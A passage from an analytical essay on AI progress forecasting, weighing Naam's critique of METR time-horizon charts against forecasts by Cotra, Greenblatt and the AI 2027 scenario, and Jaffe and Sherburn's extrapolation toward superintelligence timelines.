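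The models' solutions were also unoriginal, in that none of the 540 Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a major component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so this result reflects the problems more than a difference between people and AI. Combining and adjusting known methods was enough to do very well on them. Most inventions in the patent record are similar, but the result doesn't show whether AI could make the rarer discoveries on which later work depends.

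Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is much less capable in everyday work than the trend charts suggest. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimated from the usual trends that the best models in September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. In the companies' data, the tasks at that success rate were 133 and 177 times shorter, taking a person about 12 and 9 minutes.

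A gap this large is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that AI can take over, but it doesn't by itself show that progress is slow. If the horizon on real tasks were always a hundredth of the horizon on test tasks, it would still double just as often. Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, it would be a serious problem for the forecasts, but so far the evidence is four months of data from one company.

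The 80% standard may also exaggerate the gap. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 80% of the time, and one that failed at anything else would have no 80% horizon. People may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. To measure the trend properly, the companies would have to give each new model the same sample of real tasks.

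Naam's data and METR's assessment can both be right. A programmer who has to correct an AI's work every ten minutes may still finish twice as fast. But the process still depends on people, and as long as it does, their speed limits how far the feedback can go.

### How the forecasters have done

The best argument for extending trends is that AI has recently advanced faster than some careful forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

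Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a good example because she gave her reasons. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of about seven months implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that estimate because progress might have sped up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She had extrapolated sensibly from a trend that was probably already changing.

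A few forecasts can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume a slowdown without a specific cause. They are weaker evidence that trends can predict a break, since even Cotra, who extended a trend and allowed for some acceleration, expected too little progress. The errors also aren't independent. If one change in training methods improved results on many tests, that single surprise would make the forecasts for all of them too low.

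Forecasters can also be right on one measure and wrong on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, judging by how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. Naam finds that its task lengths are more than 100 times too long for the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google.

The choice of measure affects forecasts just as much. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. This raised the estimated chance that better experimental judgement alone would lead to runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that experimental judgement improves as fast in real AI research as it does on their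 eight problems. It also relies on the measure that showed a break. The final scores from the same runs have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, and would give no reason to expect a recent acceleration to continue.
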